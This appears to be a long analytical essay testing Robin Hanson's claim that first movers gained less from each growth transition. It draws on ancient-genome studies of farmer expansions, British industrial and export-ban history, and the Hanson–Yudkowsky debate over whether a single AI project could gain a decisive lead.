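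At least one local adopted the farmers' way of life. Dragsholm Man, buried at about the time farming arrived, had hunter-gatherer ancestry but ate a farmer's diet, and his grave goods were those of the newcomers. People like him left few traces in the later population.

More hunter-gatherers survived farther east. *Paleogenomic Evidence for Multi-generational Mixing between Neolithic Farmers and Mesolithic Hunter-Gatherers* notes that the change to farming in the Baltic region was gradual and brought little or no farmer ancestry. It also describes a person from Romania who lived well after farming arrived there but whose ancestry was mostly hunter-gatherer. *A genomic Neolithic time transect of hunter-farmer admixture in central Poland* found unmixed hunter-gatherers as late as 4300 BC, and repeated mixing over three millennia. These places fit Hanson's picture of locals who adapted in time,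 but they were exceptions. Across Europe, farmer ancestry exceeded 75 percent after the transition.

In Africa, the best-studied case is the expansion of people who spoke Bantu languages. It began in the west of the continent 6,000 to 4,000 years ago and eventually reached the far south. *The genetic legacy of the expansion of Bantu-speaking peoples in Africa* (Fortes-Lima, Burgarella and colleagues, 2023) studied 1,763 living people and 12 ancient genomes. Genetic diversity among Bantu speakers declined with distance from western Africa, as it would if small groups had repeatedly split off and moved on. The migrants also received significant ancestry from local peoples, though the amount varied by region. *Whole genomes from Angola and Mozambique inform about the origins and dispersals* estimated that 99 percent of the ancestry in its Angolan sample and 97 percent in its Mozambican sample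 came from Bantu speakers. Mixing was more noticeable farther south, where it began within centuries of the migrants' arrival, according to *Ancient genomes reveal complex patterns of population movement, interaction, and replacement*. In Zambia, two BaTwa populations who still live by fishing and foraging retain ancestry from earlier hunter-gatherers.

Hanson therefore underestimated the farmers' advantage. Over most of Europe and large parts of Africa, farmers supplied three-quarters or more of the later population. This makes the spread of farming look more like the spread of modern humans, who almost entirely replaced earlier human species, and it weakens his claim that first movers gained much less the second time. These genomes do not test his figure for Bali.

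### How a small leak could have changed the result

Farmers could have displaced the hunter-gatherers by outnumbering them, without killing anyone. LaPolice and his co-authors assume that farmland supported about twenty times as many people as the same land did under hunting and gathering. Even if every hunter-gatherer family had stayed where it was and kept its numbers up, farmers filling the land around them would have made up 20 of every 21 people, or about 95 percent. No one knows how the Danish hunter-gatherers actually disappeared.

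The result could have been very different if slightly more locals had learned to farm. In a simpler version of LaPolice and his co-authors' model, farmers start at one end of a 3,000-kilometre line, with hunter-gatherers along the rest of it. If the farmers convert roughly one hunter-gatherer for every ten farmers in each generation, the farmers' ancestry ends up below half, because converts also have large families, whose children move on with the front and fill new land. This modest rate of learning would have been enough to produce Hanson's 20 to 50 percent.

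The actual rate was much lower. The full simulation matched the ancestry of 618 early European farmers only when fewer than one farmer in a thousand converted a hunter-gatherer each year, or about one in forty over a generation, and nearly everyone had children within their own group. *A three-population wave-of-advance model for the European early Neolithic* (Aoki, 2020) reached a similar conclusion with equations in which hunter-gatherers live alongside both immigrant farmers and converts.

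Secrecy cannot explain why so few hunter-gatherers took up farming. Farmers lived within reach of Denmark for a thousand years before farming spread there, and imported axes suggest that the locals traded with them. The locals may have had little reason to change. They got most of their protein from the sea, and their coasts may have supported enough people to keep farmers out. Early farming also tended to make people less healthy, through poorer diets and more disease. Its great advantage was that it could feed more people per square kilometre, but no single family would notice this when deciding whether to give up fishing.

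UberTool could gain from the same kind of reluctance. A company that still profits from its old methods may be slow to replace them, even if it sees a better way. But it would feel the competition much sooner than the fishermen did, because an undersold firm loses customers within months, while the farmers' advantage took generations to show in their numbers.

### What became of the first farmers

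Denmark's first farmers lasted only about 1,000 years before people with ancestry from the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas replaced them, almost as thoroughly as the farmers had replaced the hunter-gatherers. Allentoft and colleagues estimate that steppe groups supplied 60 to 85 percent of the later population's ancestry, and local farmers only 3 to 18 percent. Britain had a similar upheaval. *Diachronic reuse of Neolithic burial monuments by Bronze Age newcomers* found that most people in south-western Britain after about 2550 BC had ancestry related mainly to continental groups known for their bell-shaped beakers.

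These newcomers did not bring a new growth mode. In Denmark, chemical traces in bones show no clear change in diet when they arrived. Plague was widespread at the time, and the farming population may already have been shrinking. A near-complete replacement can therefore happen without anything like the invention of farming, so disease or conflict may also have contributed to the earlier one. Farming was probably still its main cause, since the same thing happened across most of a continent and farmland could feed far more people.

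The places that farmed first also lost their lead. Olsson and Paik (2020), in *A Western Reversal Since the Neolithic?*, estimated when farming reached 64 countries in Europe, the Middle East, North Africa and south-western Asia, and compared this with their income per person in 2005. Countries that began 1,000 years earlier were on average about 39 percent poorer. Across 283 regions within Europe, those with the same head start had incomes about a third lower.

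Worldwide, the relationship is the opposite. Among 158 countries, 1,000 extra years of farming went with an income about 16 percent higher. Both results can be true because countries that got their crops and animals from the Fertile Crescent, where farming began earliest, are richer on average than those that got theirs from other centres, but within this western group, the countries that started farming later are richer. Olsson and Paik found a similar pattern within East Asia and within sub-Saharan Africa.

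Olsson and Paik explain the reversal by arguing that early farming led to early states, which took a great deal from their subjects, while younger states on the edges of the farming world had institutions that shared power more widely and later proved better for innovation. They call their evidence suggestive, since much else happened over several thousand years. The reversal was already appearing between 1500 and 1800, so the Industrial Revolution cannot fully explain it. The comparison is also between places, but many of the first farmers' descendants moved to Europe, where *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* finds that Anatolian farmer ancestry is now most concentrated around the Mediterranean.

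By Olsson and Paik's dates, Syria took up farming about 4,100 years before Denmark, long enough for between four and five doublings at the farming era's usual pace. Syria's early farmers could not keep using this lead to gain a larger share of the world, because their own land filled up. Once Denmark had farming, it could fill its land too, and an advantage in anything else could put it ahead.

### Farming's success and the first farmers' success

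Hanson's later growth model, in which farming substitutes for hunting, is about how a way of life succeeds. The UberTool scenario also requires that the people who started the new way of life end up with most of the gains.

| Condition | Farming as a way of life | The people who farmed first |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding | Yes: more food supported more farmers | Only until their land filled up |
| Generality | High: food was most of the economy, though the Alps and the far north were difficult | The same, but crops and animals had to suit each new climate |
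| Self-sufficiency | Yes: farmers brought seed and livestock with them | Partial: several early centres contributed |
| Exclusivity | Not needed: every convert added to farming's share | Poor worldwide, but strong where few locals converted |
| Room to grow | Ample, at about a kilometre a year | Limited by distance, seas and other farmers |
| Rivalry | Strong: fields took over hunting grounds | Strong against hunter-gatherers, and later against other farmers |

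Bantu speakers are the closest example of a single regional group that grew enormously through farming. They now number about 350 million and occupy some nine million square kilometres of Africa. Even after at least 4,000 years of expansion, and counting everyone whose ancestors joined them, they make up about 4 percent of humanity.

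## Industrial and farming economies

Farming began in several places, but industry had one clear first mover, Britain. Harley (2013), in *British and European Industrialization*, describes modern growth as population and average incomes rising together, first in nineteenth-century Britain and later on the Continent and in the United States. Economic historians disagree about exactly when this growth began. McCloskey (2009), in *Britain, China, and the Irrelevance of Stage Theories*, suggests that 1820, give or take forty years, is accurate enough for most purposes.

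Britain is a closer match for UberTool than the early farmers were, because its government knew the country's machines were valuable and tried for more than a century to stop their export.

### Britain's share of the world

The economic historian Angus Maddison spent much of his career estimating past populations and incomes. The population estimates of Maddison (2003), in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, give these shares of the world total:

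| | 1500 | 1700 | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 | 1950 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.9% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Western Europe, including the UK | 13.1% | 13.5% | 12.8% | 14.7% | 14.6% | 12.1% | 6.4% |
| United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 3.6% | 6.2% | 7.0% | 5.5% |

Britain did much better in manufacturing. The next table takes its shares of world output from Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*.

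| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9% | 4.3% | 19.9% | 22.9% | 18.5% |
| Europe, including the UK | 23.2% | 28.1% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 62.0% |
| United States | 0.1% | 0.8% | 7.2% | 14.7% | 23.6% |
| China | 32.8% | 33.3% | 19.7% | 12.5% | 6.2% |
| South Asia | 24.5% | 19.7% | 8.6% | 2.8% | 1.7% |

The United States had overtaken Britain by 1900, and Britain's share of industrial production was 14 percent in 1913, according to figures from Fordham University. Britain dominated some products far more than manufacturing as a whole. The historian Eric Hobsbawm estimates that in the mid-nineteenth century Britain produced perhaps two-thirds of the world's coal, half its iron, and about half its commercially made cotton cloth (reprinted on The Victorian Web, 2001). He puts Britain's share of all manufactures in 1840 at a little under a third, which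 is hard to reconcile with the table. He may have left out more of the goods that people made by hand at home.

The ratio of British manufacturing to the rest of the world's rose about fifteenfold between 1750 and 1880, doubling about every 33 years. If Britain had kept up that pace, it would have reached half of world manufacturing in about 1938.

Britain's share of total output was always lower. In 1870 the United Kingdom had 31.4 million people and an income of $3,190 a head in 1990 prices, according to figures that McCloskey takes from Maddison, so its output was about $100 billion. Even if everyone else had lived on $400 a head, roughly subsistence in these units, Britain would have produced only 17 percent of the world total. The standard estimates put its actual share at about 9 percent, the highest in any year they cover. Western Europe as a whole produced about a third of world output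 between 1870 and 1913.

Britain has since grown more slowly than the countries that copied it. Its output rose about 33-fold between 1820 and 2001. Over the same period, according to the OECD's *The World Economy*, output rose 47-fold in Western Europe and 679-fold in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand combined. (The British figure for 1820 covers all of Ireland, which exaggerates the difference a little.)

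### Hanson's count of descendants

In *History of Transition Inequality*, Hanson measured Western Europeans' gain from industry by their number of descendants. He wrote that Western Europe had about 18 percent of world population in 1500 and about 4 percent in 2008. He thought it unlikely that more than half of living people descended from the Western Europeans of 1500, and concluded that this group had gained "less than a relative factor of 2.5" in descendants.

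Hanson's inputs give a slightly larger number, since 50 divided by 18 is about 2.8. His starting share of 18 percent also looks too high. Maddison's figure for 1500 is 13.1 percent, which would make the gain as much as 3.8-fold. Hanson may have used the wrong series, since 18 percent is close to the usual estimate of Western Europe's share of world output at that date.

Half of humanity was only Hanson's upper limit, and it counts someone with a single Western European ancestor in 1500 as much as someone with only Western European ancestors. The genetic studies of early farmers measured shares of ancestry. For a rough upper limit on that measure, suppose that everybody living in Western Europe, Latin America and the four English-speaking settler countries in 2001 had only Western European ancestors. They made up 20.5 percent of humanity, so the gain would be 1.6-fold. The real gain is probably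 smaller, because many people in the Americas have Indigenous, African, Asian or Eastern European ancestors. Hanson's slip made the gain look too small, but the stricter count by shares of ancestry supports his conclusion.

Britain probably gained more than its neighbours, a difference that is lost when Western Europe as a whole is treated as the first mover. If everyone in the United Kingdom and the four settler countries had only British ancestors, Britain's share of ancestry would have risen sevenfold since 1500. The true increase is far smaller, because people from many countries settled in the United States.

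Industry caused only part of this. Conquest and disease had devastated the Americas long before there were factories. Maddison estimates that Mexico's population fell from 7.5 million to 2.5 million between 1500 and 1600. The largest movement of settlers came later, by steamship and railway, and the population of the four settler countries rose from 11 million in 1820 to 111 million in 1913.

The number of descendants also became a worse measure of success at about this time. Clark (2006) argues in *A Farewell to Alms* that before 1800 better production methods increased the population but not average incomes. In pre-industrial England, the richest men had twice as many surviving children as the poorest. Fertility then fell, beginning with the upper classes, and new technology raised incomes instead. An industrial leader could therefore become very rich without leaving many more descendants.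 Hanson acknowledged that Western Europeans had gained more in output than in population.

| What to count | Share in 1500 | Later share | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with any Western European ancestor in 1500, on Hanson's figures | 18% | At most 50% | At most 2.8-fold |
| Western European ancestry | 13.1% | At most about 20.5% in 2001 | At most 1.6-fold |
| Output of Western Europe | About 18% | About 33% in 1913 | 1.8-fold |
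| Output of Western Europe and the four settler countries | About 18% | About 57% in 1950 | About threefold |
| People in the United Kingdom, later with British India | 0.9% | About 20% in 1913 | About 22-fold |

### The bans on emigration and machine exports

Between 1695 and 1799 Parliament passed a series of Acts to keep industrial skills and equipment in the country. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists eight that dealt with textiles, including one from 1718 that also covered the metal trades. Two more Acts on the metal trades followed in 1785 and 1786, and the second also banned exports of equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather goods. In 1799 Parliament extended the penalties for luring manufacturing workers abroad to anyone who recruited coal miners.

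Foreign governments wanted the workers as much as the machines. According to a history published by Grove Atlantic, no reliable textbooks or journals explained how things were done, so the most effective way to steal an innovation was to bribe a skilled workman to leave his employer. For several decades, John Holker, a Catholic born near Manchester, collected samples and tools for the French government and persuaded experienced workers to move to France, as ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes. From the 1780s, Americans founded societies to encourage skilled workers to immigrate.

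Samuel Slater became the best known of these emigrants. He had apprenticed in a Derbyshire cotton mill that used Richard Arkwright's spinning machinery. In 1789, having memorized the designs, he sailed for the United States posing as a farm worker. Within about a year he had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island, 21 years after Arkwright's patent.

Others left less discreetly. When Samuel Mearbeck arrived in Boston with his cutlery tools, customs officers asked how he had got out of England without swearing a false oath. He answered with a line from the satirist Samuel Butler that puts the blame for an oath on whoever imposes it. The officers laughed and wrote it down. Smuggling machinery was also a business. Smugglers loaded heavy machines at major ports and could insure them against loss, according to the blog post *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, which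 draws on Jeremy's article.

Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 but kept restrictions on machinery, with licences for some exports, until 1843. Jeremy concludes that by then the policy had become contradictory and unenforceable. Many British industrialists had opposed it, partly because the bans limited their market and encouraged other countries to develop their own machines, according to Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*.

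UberTool would have some advantages over the British state in keeping its technology secret. It could guard one building, whereas Britain had to watch a whole coastline and many thousands of workers who knew how the machines worked. But UberTool would face the same conflict between secrecy and sales once its departments had something they could sell at a profit.

Secrecy was only one obstacle to copying. In *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, Jeremy finds that entrepreneurs around Philadelphia took up only parts of the new technology, and that their choices depended on markets and technical constraints as well as on official efforts to help or hinder them. Buyers also found that a machine or a set of drawings was often not enough without an experienced engineer.

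### How long the followers took

A country following Britain could have a working machine decades before it had an industrial economy. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated manufacturing per person in each country, with Britain's level in 1900 set at 100. In his figures, which Macmillan's *A History of Western Society* reproduces, Britain was at 16 in 1800 and 25 in 1830. Drawing straight lines between his estimates for other countries gives the approximate years when they reached those levels.

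| Country | Britain's 1800 level | Lag | Britain's 1830 level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 1834 | 34 years | 1854 | 24 years |
| United States | 1839 | 39 years | 1865 | 35 years |
| France | 1845 | 45 years | 1872 | 42 years |
| Germany | 1862 | 62 years | 1880 | 50 years |
| Austria-Hungary | 1882 | 82 years | 1903 | 73 years |
| Italy | 1896 | 96 years | 1912 | 82 years |
| Russia | 1903 | 103 years | After 1913 | More than 83 years |
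| China and India | After 1913 | More than 113 years | After 1913 | More than 83 years |

Every country that reached both levels by 1913 trailed Britain by less at the second level than at the first. By that year the United States had passed Britain, 126 to 115.

British output doubled about every 34 years between 1820 and 1870, so Britain's forty-year lead over Belgium and the United States amounted to only about one doubling.

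In China and India, by contrast, manufacturing per person fell between 1750 and 1913, from 8 to 3 in China and from 7 to 2 in India. Secrecy can't explain this, because British machinery was on open sale for most of the later part of the period. Clark observes that by 1900 Bombay and Shanghai were fully integrated into the British economy in transport costs, capital markets and institutions. He argues that machines and materials were easy to export, but the social environment that made people work together productively was not. Colonial rule is a rival explanation for India. In either case, the leading countries kept their advantage for reasons that had little to do with secrecy, much as farmers had kept theirs over the Danish fishermen.

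### Substitutes and complements

Hanson's growth model suggests another difference between farming and industry. In the CES version, Hanson combines the old mode's output, *x*, with the new mode's, *y*:

*C* = (*x*<sup>*a*</sup> + *y*<sup>*a*</sup>)<sup>1/*a*</sup>

The power *a* determines how the two modes interact. When *a* equals 1, their outputs add up. Hanson calls the modes substitutes when *a* is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, meaning that each makes the other more useful. If *a* is extremely large, total output equals the larger of the two, so the economy switches abruptly when the new mode overtakes the old. His best fit gave 2.4 for the transition from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the transition from farming to industry.

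The growth rate of *C* is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, with weights in the ratio (*y*/*x*)<sup>*a*</sup>. For the new mode's weight to rise from 10 to 90 percent, (*y*/*x*)<sup>*a*</sup> has to double 6.3 times, as the ratio of market shares did in steelmaking, so *y*/*x* has to double 6.3/*a* times.

With *a* at 2.4, the transition to farming took only 2.6 doublings of the ratio, or about 2,400 years at the farming era's pace. The transition to industry takes 67 doublings at 6.3 years each, or nearly 430 years, from about 1806 to 2234 if the midpoint is 2020, as in Hanson's fit. Although shorter in years, the transition to industry takes about 25 times as many doublings of the new mode, which is why the world economy could be doubling every 15 years or so when the industrial mode alone would double every 6.3.

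Under competition, the same weights are also the two modes' shares of income. The new mode's output can grow enormously while its prices fall so far that its producers' share of income rises slowly. For example, a piece of cotton cloth that cost 70 or 80 shillings in the 1780s cost about 5 in the 1850s, according to McCloskey, so buyers got much of the benefit of better machinery.

Hanson explains the different powers by arguing that hunters and farmers competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied better tools to farms. The British record fits this reasonably well. McCloskey cites figures showing that productivity grew by 2.6 percent a year in cotton between 1780 and 1860, and by about 0.7 percent in agriculture, which still made up nearly a third of national income. Even in 1851, far fewer people worked in textiles than on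 farms, and slightly fewer than in domestic service. A leader in spinning still needed farmers, builders and servants, whose work had changed much less.

The evidence for the exact powers is weak, because the CES model's squared error is only 8.5 percent smaller than that of the sum of four exponentials. Hanson also warns against taking the labels literally, because a midpoint of 2020 would mean that much of the non-farming economy still belongs to the "old" mode.

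He suggests that the new mode might be the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took about a century to double. If he is right, the last great acceleration in growth came from people publishing what they knew, which counts against the UberTool scenario.

### Empire and the income gap

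A commenter on Hanson's post objected that the inequality that mattered was in power, not genetic or cultural success. By that measure, Britain's lead looks much larger. In 1913 the United Kingdom had 46 million people and India 304 million, so Britain ruled about a fifth of humanity even without the rest of its empire.

Industry made much of this expansion possible. Steamships carried troops up rivers and across oceans, and factories supplied weapons that few of Britain's opponents could match. European states divided up nearly all of Africa in the last decades of the nineteenth century. But the East India Company had taken control of Bengal by the 1760s, when factories still mattered little, and small Spanish expeditions had conquered large states in the Americas long before that. Industry therefore accounts for only part of the 22-fold gain.

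The empire did not bring Britain a growing share of world output either. Britain's share of world manufacturing fell after 1880, while it was still taking territory in Africa. McCloskey argues that imperialism had little effect on European growth. India became independent in 1947, and most of the other colonies followed within a few decades. Still, Britain had ruled a fifth of the world's people while producing less than a tenth of the world's output. A group with a temporary lead could greatly harm others, or control them for generations, without coming close to UberTool's goal.

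The income gap has outlasted the empires. According to Maddison's earlier book, *The World Economy* (2001), today's rich countries were poorer than Asia and Africa in the year 1000, but by the end of the twentieth century average income in the United States was about 20 times that in Africa. Macmillan's *The American Promise* puts production per person in the United States in 1850 at about five times that in Africa and China. The gap with Africa therefore grew roughly fourfold after 1850, by which time several countries had industrialised and Britain no longer banned machinery exports.

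This is good evidence that starting early mattered more than Hanson's count of descendants suggests. It is weaker evidence of an advantage to a lone first mover, because many of today's rich countries copied Britain, and some began industrializing a century later. Japan had 2.4 percent of world manufacturing in 1900, less than in 1750, and is now rich.

### Landowners, workers and horses

Within the industrial countries, unskilled workers gained most. British economists of the early nineteenth century had expected population growth on a fixed supply of land to make landowners rich and keep workers poor, but land became much less of a constraint. Clark estimates that owners of land and capital typically received half or more of all income in farming societies, and normally receive less than a quarter in industrial ones.

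Owners could grow richer even as their share of income fell. If income per person rises tenfold and the owners' share falls from a half to a quarter, their income per head of population still rises fivefold. Landowners as a group did worse than owners of capital, particularly in Britain after about 1870, when cheap grain brought from North America by railway and steamship pushed down farm rents.

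Some groups did lose outright. Power looms ruined many handloom weavers. Britain had about a million working horses in the early nineteenth century. A hundred years later engines had replaced most of them, because the horses' work was no longer worth the cost of their feed. Clark points out that nothing guaranteed that unskilled workers would fare better than the horses, or guarantees that growth will keep favouring them.

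### Britain and the industrial countries on the six conditions

| Condition | Britain alone | The early industrial countries together |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding | Yes: output doubled about every 34 years in the mid-nineteenth century | Yes, and faster in the United States |
| Generality | Slow: cotton and transport improved well before most other work | Broad by the early twentieth century |
| Self-sufficiency | Weak: Britain imported all its raw cotton and needed foreign customers | Stronger, though they still imported raw materials |
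| Exclusivity | About 35 to 45 years over the nearest followers | More than a century over China and India |
| Room to grow | Limited at home, large overseas | Ample, especially in North America |
| Rivalry | Mixed: buyers and suppliers shared the gains | Strong against Asian hand producers and colonised peoples |

Britain was less self-sufficient than early humans or the first farmers. Its leading industry spun cotton, which does not grow in Britain, and by the early nineteenth century most of that cotton came from the American South, where enslaved people grew it. The United States was Britain's main cotton supplier and a major customer for its goods for decades before it overtook Britain in manufacturing.

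## Why first movers seem to have gained less each time

In June 2008, five months before he proposed UberTool, Hanson argued that first movers had gained less with each new growth mode. *History of Transition Inequality* starts with the first many-celled organisms, whose lineage was probably tiny but came to dominate the metabolism of life on Earth, if not its mass. Early humans replaced nearly everyone else. By Hanson's figures, invading farmers supplied 20 to 50 percent of the later population, and Western Europeans gained less than 2.5-fold from industry.

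Readers disputed the first case. One commented that many-celled organisms dominate only the tiny fraction of life that people find interesting to look at. The first user of DNA would be a stronger example, because all known life descends from it.

Ancient genomes also suggest that farmers replaced most of the earlier population across much of Europe and Africa, so first movers' gains fell less between early humans and farmers than Hanson thought, and the clearest drop came with industry. Part of that drop comes from the size of the group he chose. A group that starts with a ten-thousandth of the population can increase its share 10,000-fold, but Western Europe already had about 18 percent of the world's people in 1500 by Hanson's figure. Its share could therefore have grown at most about 5.6-fold, even if its descendants had replaced everyone else. Maddison's lower figure of 13.1 percent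 would raise this limit to about 7.6-fold.

A series this short could also decline by chance. Three gains in random order would fall from largest to smallest one time in six, and four gains one time in 24. The case for a real decline therefore depends heavily on what could have caused it. Hanson proposed three causes the next day in *Outside View of Singularity*: fewer human generations pass while the economy doubles, knowledge spreads more easily, and groups depend on each other more.

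### Fewer generations per doubling

A population can outgrow its neighbours only as fast as it can raise children. The table assumes 30-year generations and a group that raises 1 percent more surviving children per generation than everyone else.

| Economy | Doubling time | Generations per doubling | Rise in the group's ratio to everyone else during one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 250,000 years | 8,300 | About 120 doublings, if nothing stopped it |
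| Farming | 900 years | 30 | 35 percent |
| Industry | 15 years | 0.5 | 0.5 percent |

Even a much larger advantage would not have helped industrial families enough. A population that doubles every 22 years, as it did on the farming frontier, grows by only about 60 percent in 15 years.

Hanson's explanation assumes that a first mover's lead lasts for a fixed fraction of a doubling time. The historical record fits this only loosely. Syria began farming four to five doubling times before Denmark did, while Britain industrialized about one doubling time before its nearest followers.

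The number of generations per doubling doesn't always fall, either. *Hyperbolic growth* lists successive doublings of world output since the year 0. The first took 1,000 years, the one that ended in 1765 took 200, and the one that ended in 1975 took 15. The next took 20 years, and the one after that was taking even longer.

Slow growth also strengthens the natural genocide effect, because family lines have more time to die out by chance. In *Natural Genocide*, Hanson argues that farming populations grew fast enough that the steadier lineages could be expected to survive indefinitely. So descendants may have become more evenly spread partly because fewer family lines died out by chance, which is not evidence about the value of a head start.

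This explanation hardly applies to a firm. A company can multiply its output within a year by hiring people and buying machines, without waiting for a new generation to grow up. Hanson notes that his argument is sensitive to changes in generation times. For machines, the nearest equivalent of a generation is the time a factory takes to build another factory. If that fell to one day while the world economy still doubled every 15 years, each doubling would contain about 5,500 generations, two-thirds as many as in the hunting era.

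### Copying without displacement

When groups cannot share what they know, a better method spreads only as the people who have it replace those who don't. Chimpanzees, for example, could not copy human brains. As people get better at learning from each other, the method can spread while its inventors' share stays much the same. Americans, for example, could copy British spinning machines. Hanson considers the decline in first movers' gains a fairly robust trend, and it is hard to dispute over the very long run.

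Farming is an awkward case for him, however. European hunter-gatherers were physically able to copy their farming neighbours, but very few did. Industrialisation also spread unevenly. Belgium and the United States followed Britain within decades, while China and India did not, although British machinery was on open sale. Leaked knowledge helps only people who have both a reason and the means to use it.

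The trend could also reverse. A reader of *Outside View of Singularity* pointed out that rivals could easily work out farming and industrial methods from the results, but that code kept on its owner's server would be extremely hard to work out. Tamper-proof hardware might protect the code even inside a robot.

Software can also ease UberTool's conflict between secrecy and sales. Yudkowsky remarked in the debate that many information companies keep their source code private and sell services. Their customers can use a program and complain about its faults without having a copy to take apart. A cotton mill could similarly sell yarn without giving customers access to its machines, but Samuel Slater worked in one and left with the design in his head. Programmers can also leave with what they know. When software leaks, the loss is more complete, because a copied program works at once, whereas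 a smuggled machine was often useless without an experienced engineer.

### Dependence on other groups

Competitors can displace each other more easily when they don't depend on each other. Hanson argues that the industrial revolution was shared by Western Europe as a whole, which explains why Britain gained little on its neighbours while the region gained much more on outsiders. As trade connects larger areas, small groups should find it harder to get far ahead, which is the other trend he calls robust.

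The industrial record supports him, but it also suggests that trade protects a leader's suppliers better than it protects the leader's competitors. Britain needed American cotton, and the United States grew rich alongside it. Indian spinners and weavers also belonged to the world economy, but British mills could make the same goods more cheaply, and Indian manufacturing shrank. Suppliers are safe only while the leader cannot make their products itself, and UberTool plans to use its tools to do that.

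Hanson's readers also said that workers who lost their jobs to industry could find work elsewhere in the economy. A technology that could do nearly every kind of work would leave few other jobs to move to. Labour is what most people have to sell, so most would then compete with the leader instead of supplying it.

### What separates the best from the second best

In November 2008 Hanson approached the same question by looking at ordinary competition. His post "Friendliness Factors" lists fifteen factors that apply when several firms are developing the next lawnmower or cell phone. The more their products differ in quality, the more each firm should fear that it won't survive this round of competition.

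Some of his factors concern what the firms start with. Firms with unequal resources make unequal products, and the inequality grows when one win makes the next easier. A firm can also gain an advantage by seizing something valuable that is easy to take and defend.

Other reasons concern product design. Suppose a product can score up to 100 points and each firm gets each design choice right half the time. With 100 choices worth one point each, about 95 percent of firms score between 40 and 60. With two choices worth 50 points each, a quarter of the firms score zero and a quarter score 100. Hanson's doubts about UberTool depend on his belief that the quality of most tools depends on many small choices, as in the first case.

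If quality follows a bell curve, a larger number of competitors makes the best firm better but shrinks its lead over the runner-up. The best of ten firms is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and 0.54 above the runner-up. The best of 100 is 2.5 above the mean but only 0.36 above the runner-up.

Leaks, shared standards and trade all narrow the differences between firms. Firms can also survive in separate niches, or own shares in each other, which gives them less reason to hide what they know. Hanson thinks leaks are the main reason farming and industry produced much less lopsided results than the origin of life, which seems to have left no trace of any rival form.

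Yudkowsky agreed with the list and suggested additions. The first was that competitors with very different designs should differ more in performance and may find it harder to adopt each other's improvements. The second was "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for its next round of work or changes how the competitor itself works. The third was whether several parties can use the same thing. Any number of people can use a good design unless patents stop them, but whoever takes over a poorly defended computer can keep others off it.

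He focused mostly on differences in design, the speed of feedback, and how early wins add up. Hanson added several of his suggestions to the list but was not sure he understood recursivity, and he saw no reason why AIs should build up more of an advantage than human teams with tools. The distinction between designs and exclusive resources matters because hunter-gatherers could have copied farming but could not have kept hunting on land that someone else had ploughed.

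### The outside view and its limits

Hanson predicted only moderate inequality because he took an outside view, forecasting from what had happened in similar cases. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo distinguished this in 1993 from an inside view, in which people imagine step by step how the case at hand will unfold. Hanson thinks people rely too heavily on the inside view, partly because they forget how quickly errors build up in a detailed story and partly because the details let them show off what they know. He expected people to say that the next transition would be an exception, as they had said of the dotcom economy.

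In "The Weak Inside View", Yudkowsky accepts the outside view for problems whose causes stay much the same. Someone planning another project of a familiar kind should trust the record of earlier projects over the plan. When the causes change, he thinks the outside view fails because people only end up arguing about which past cases are similar. He would then try to understand the new causes and draw rough conclusions where the arguments point strongly one way. For example, human engineers had doubled computing power at a fairly steady pace for decades. If minds a million times faster replaced them, he would expect progress to speed up, without claiming to know the new doubling time.

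Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the series of growth modes stopped following its pattern, and Hanson put the chance at between 1/4 and 1/2. His answer was about growth rates, not the shrinking gains of first movers. But he found that decline in the same few transitions, using much rougher measurements, so it deserves no more confidence than the growth-rate pattern. *A note on historical economic growth* calls his extrapolation of the growth rates a reasonable best guess if the pattern is fairly regular, but says there is no very strong reason to expect such regularity.

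Forecasters also have to choose which period to extrapolate from, and AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear whether they should extend the long acceleration in growth or the recent stagnation. Yudkowsky could not think of a historical case in which the two approaches had clashed, so his method has no record of success on questions like this one.

### The first replicator

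Yudkowsky counts the rise of human brains and the first replicator as the two earlier takeovers of the world, but not farming or industry. The first replicator was the molecule or group of molecules that began to copy itself and so started life.

Before then, he argues, nothing in the universe built on earlier successes. A star that burned unusually long did not pass this on to other stars. He supposes for illustration that the first replicator had one chance in 10<sup>30</sup> of forming. If it made ten billion copies, the chance of finding one rose ten-billionfold. The copying mistakes mattered more, because a few faulty copies were better at copying themselves, and some of their own faulty copies were better still. In one theory of how this began, each chemical made another more likely to form, until the last helped form the first, much as in Hanson's circles of tools.

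Hanson accepted this history, except that he thought life probably began before the Earth existed. It is a limited precedent for UberTool because the first replicator had no competitors. Nothing else could learn its methods, sell it anything, or work on the same idea. Yudkowsky also concedes that, although evolution took over the world, few copies of the first replicator are left.

In Yudkowsky's theory, the most important innovations change the process that produces other innovations. Hanson took this to mean that the arrival of human culture should have sped up growth far more than farming or industry did, but he found that the three speed-ups were similar in size. By his figures, animal brains doubled in size about every 30 million years, while the number of human hunters doubled about every 250,000 years, which is 120 times as fast. Farming sped up growth 250-fold and industry 60-fold.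 However, the first figure compares growth in brain size with growth in population, so it tests Yudkowsky's theory only weakly.

Yudkowsky replied that growth was the wrong thing to measure. A new kind of wolf that hunts 20 percent better but burns 10 percent more energy could replace the old kind and leave fewer wolves in total, since prey is limited. He did later call farming a watershed, mainly because settled life led to trade, debt records and writing, and because surplus food supported specialists.

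The example shows a real weakness in Hanson's measure of first movers' gains, which counted their descendants. Readers of *History of Transition Inequality* had already suggested that power was a better measure. But if population and output cannot test Yudkowsky's theory, it needs some other test. Hanson said he could not see how Yudkowsky could have much confidence in ideas that he could not connect to data. Yudkowsky answered that a rough prediction does not have to fit the data nearly as closely as a forecast of the next doubling time does.

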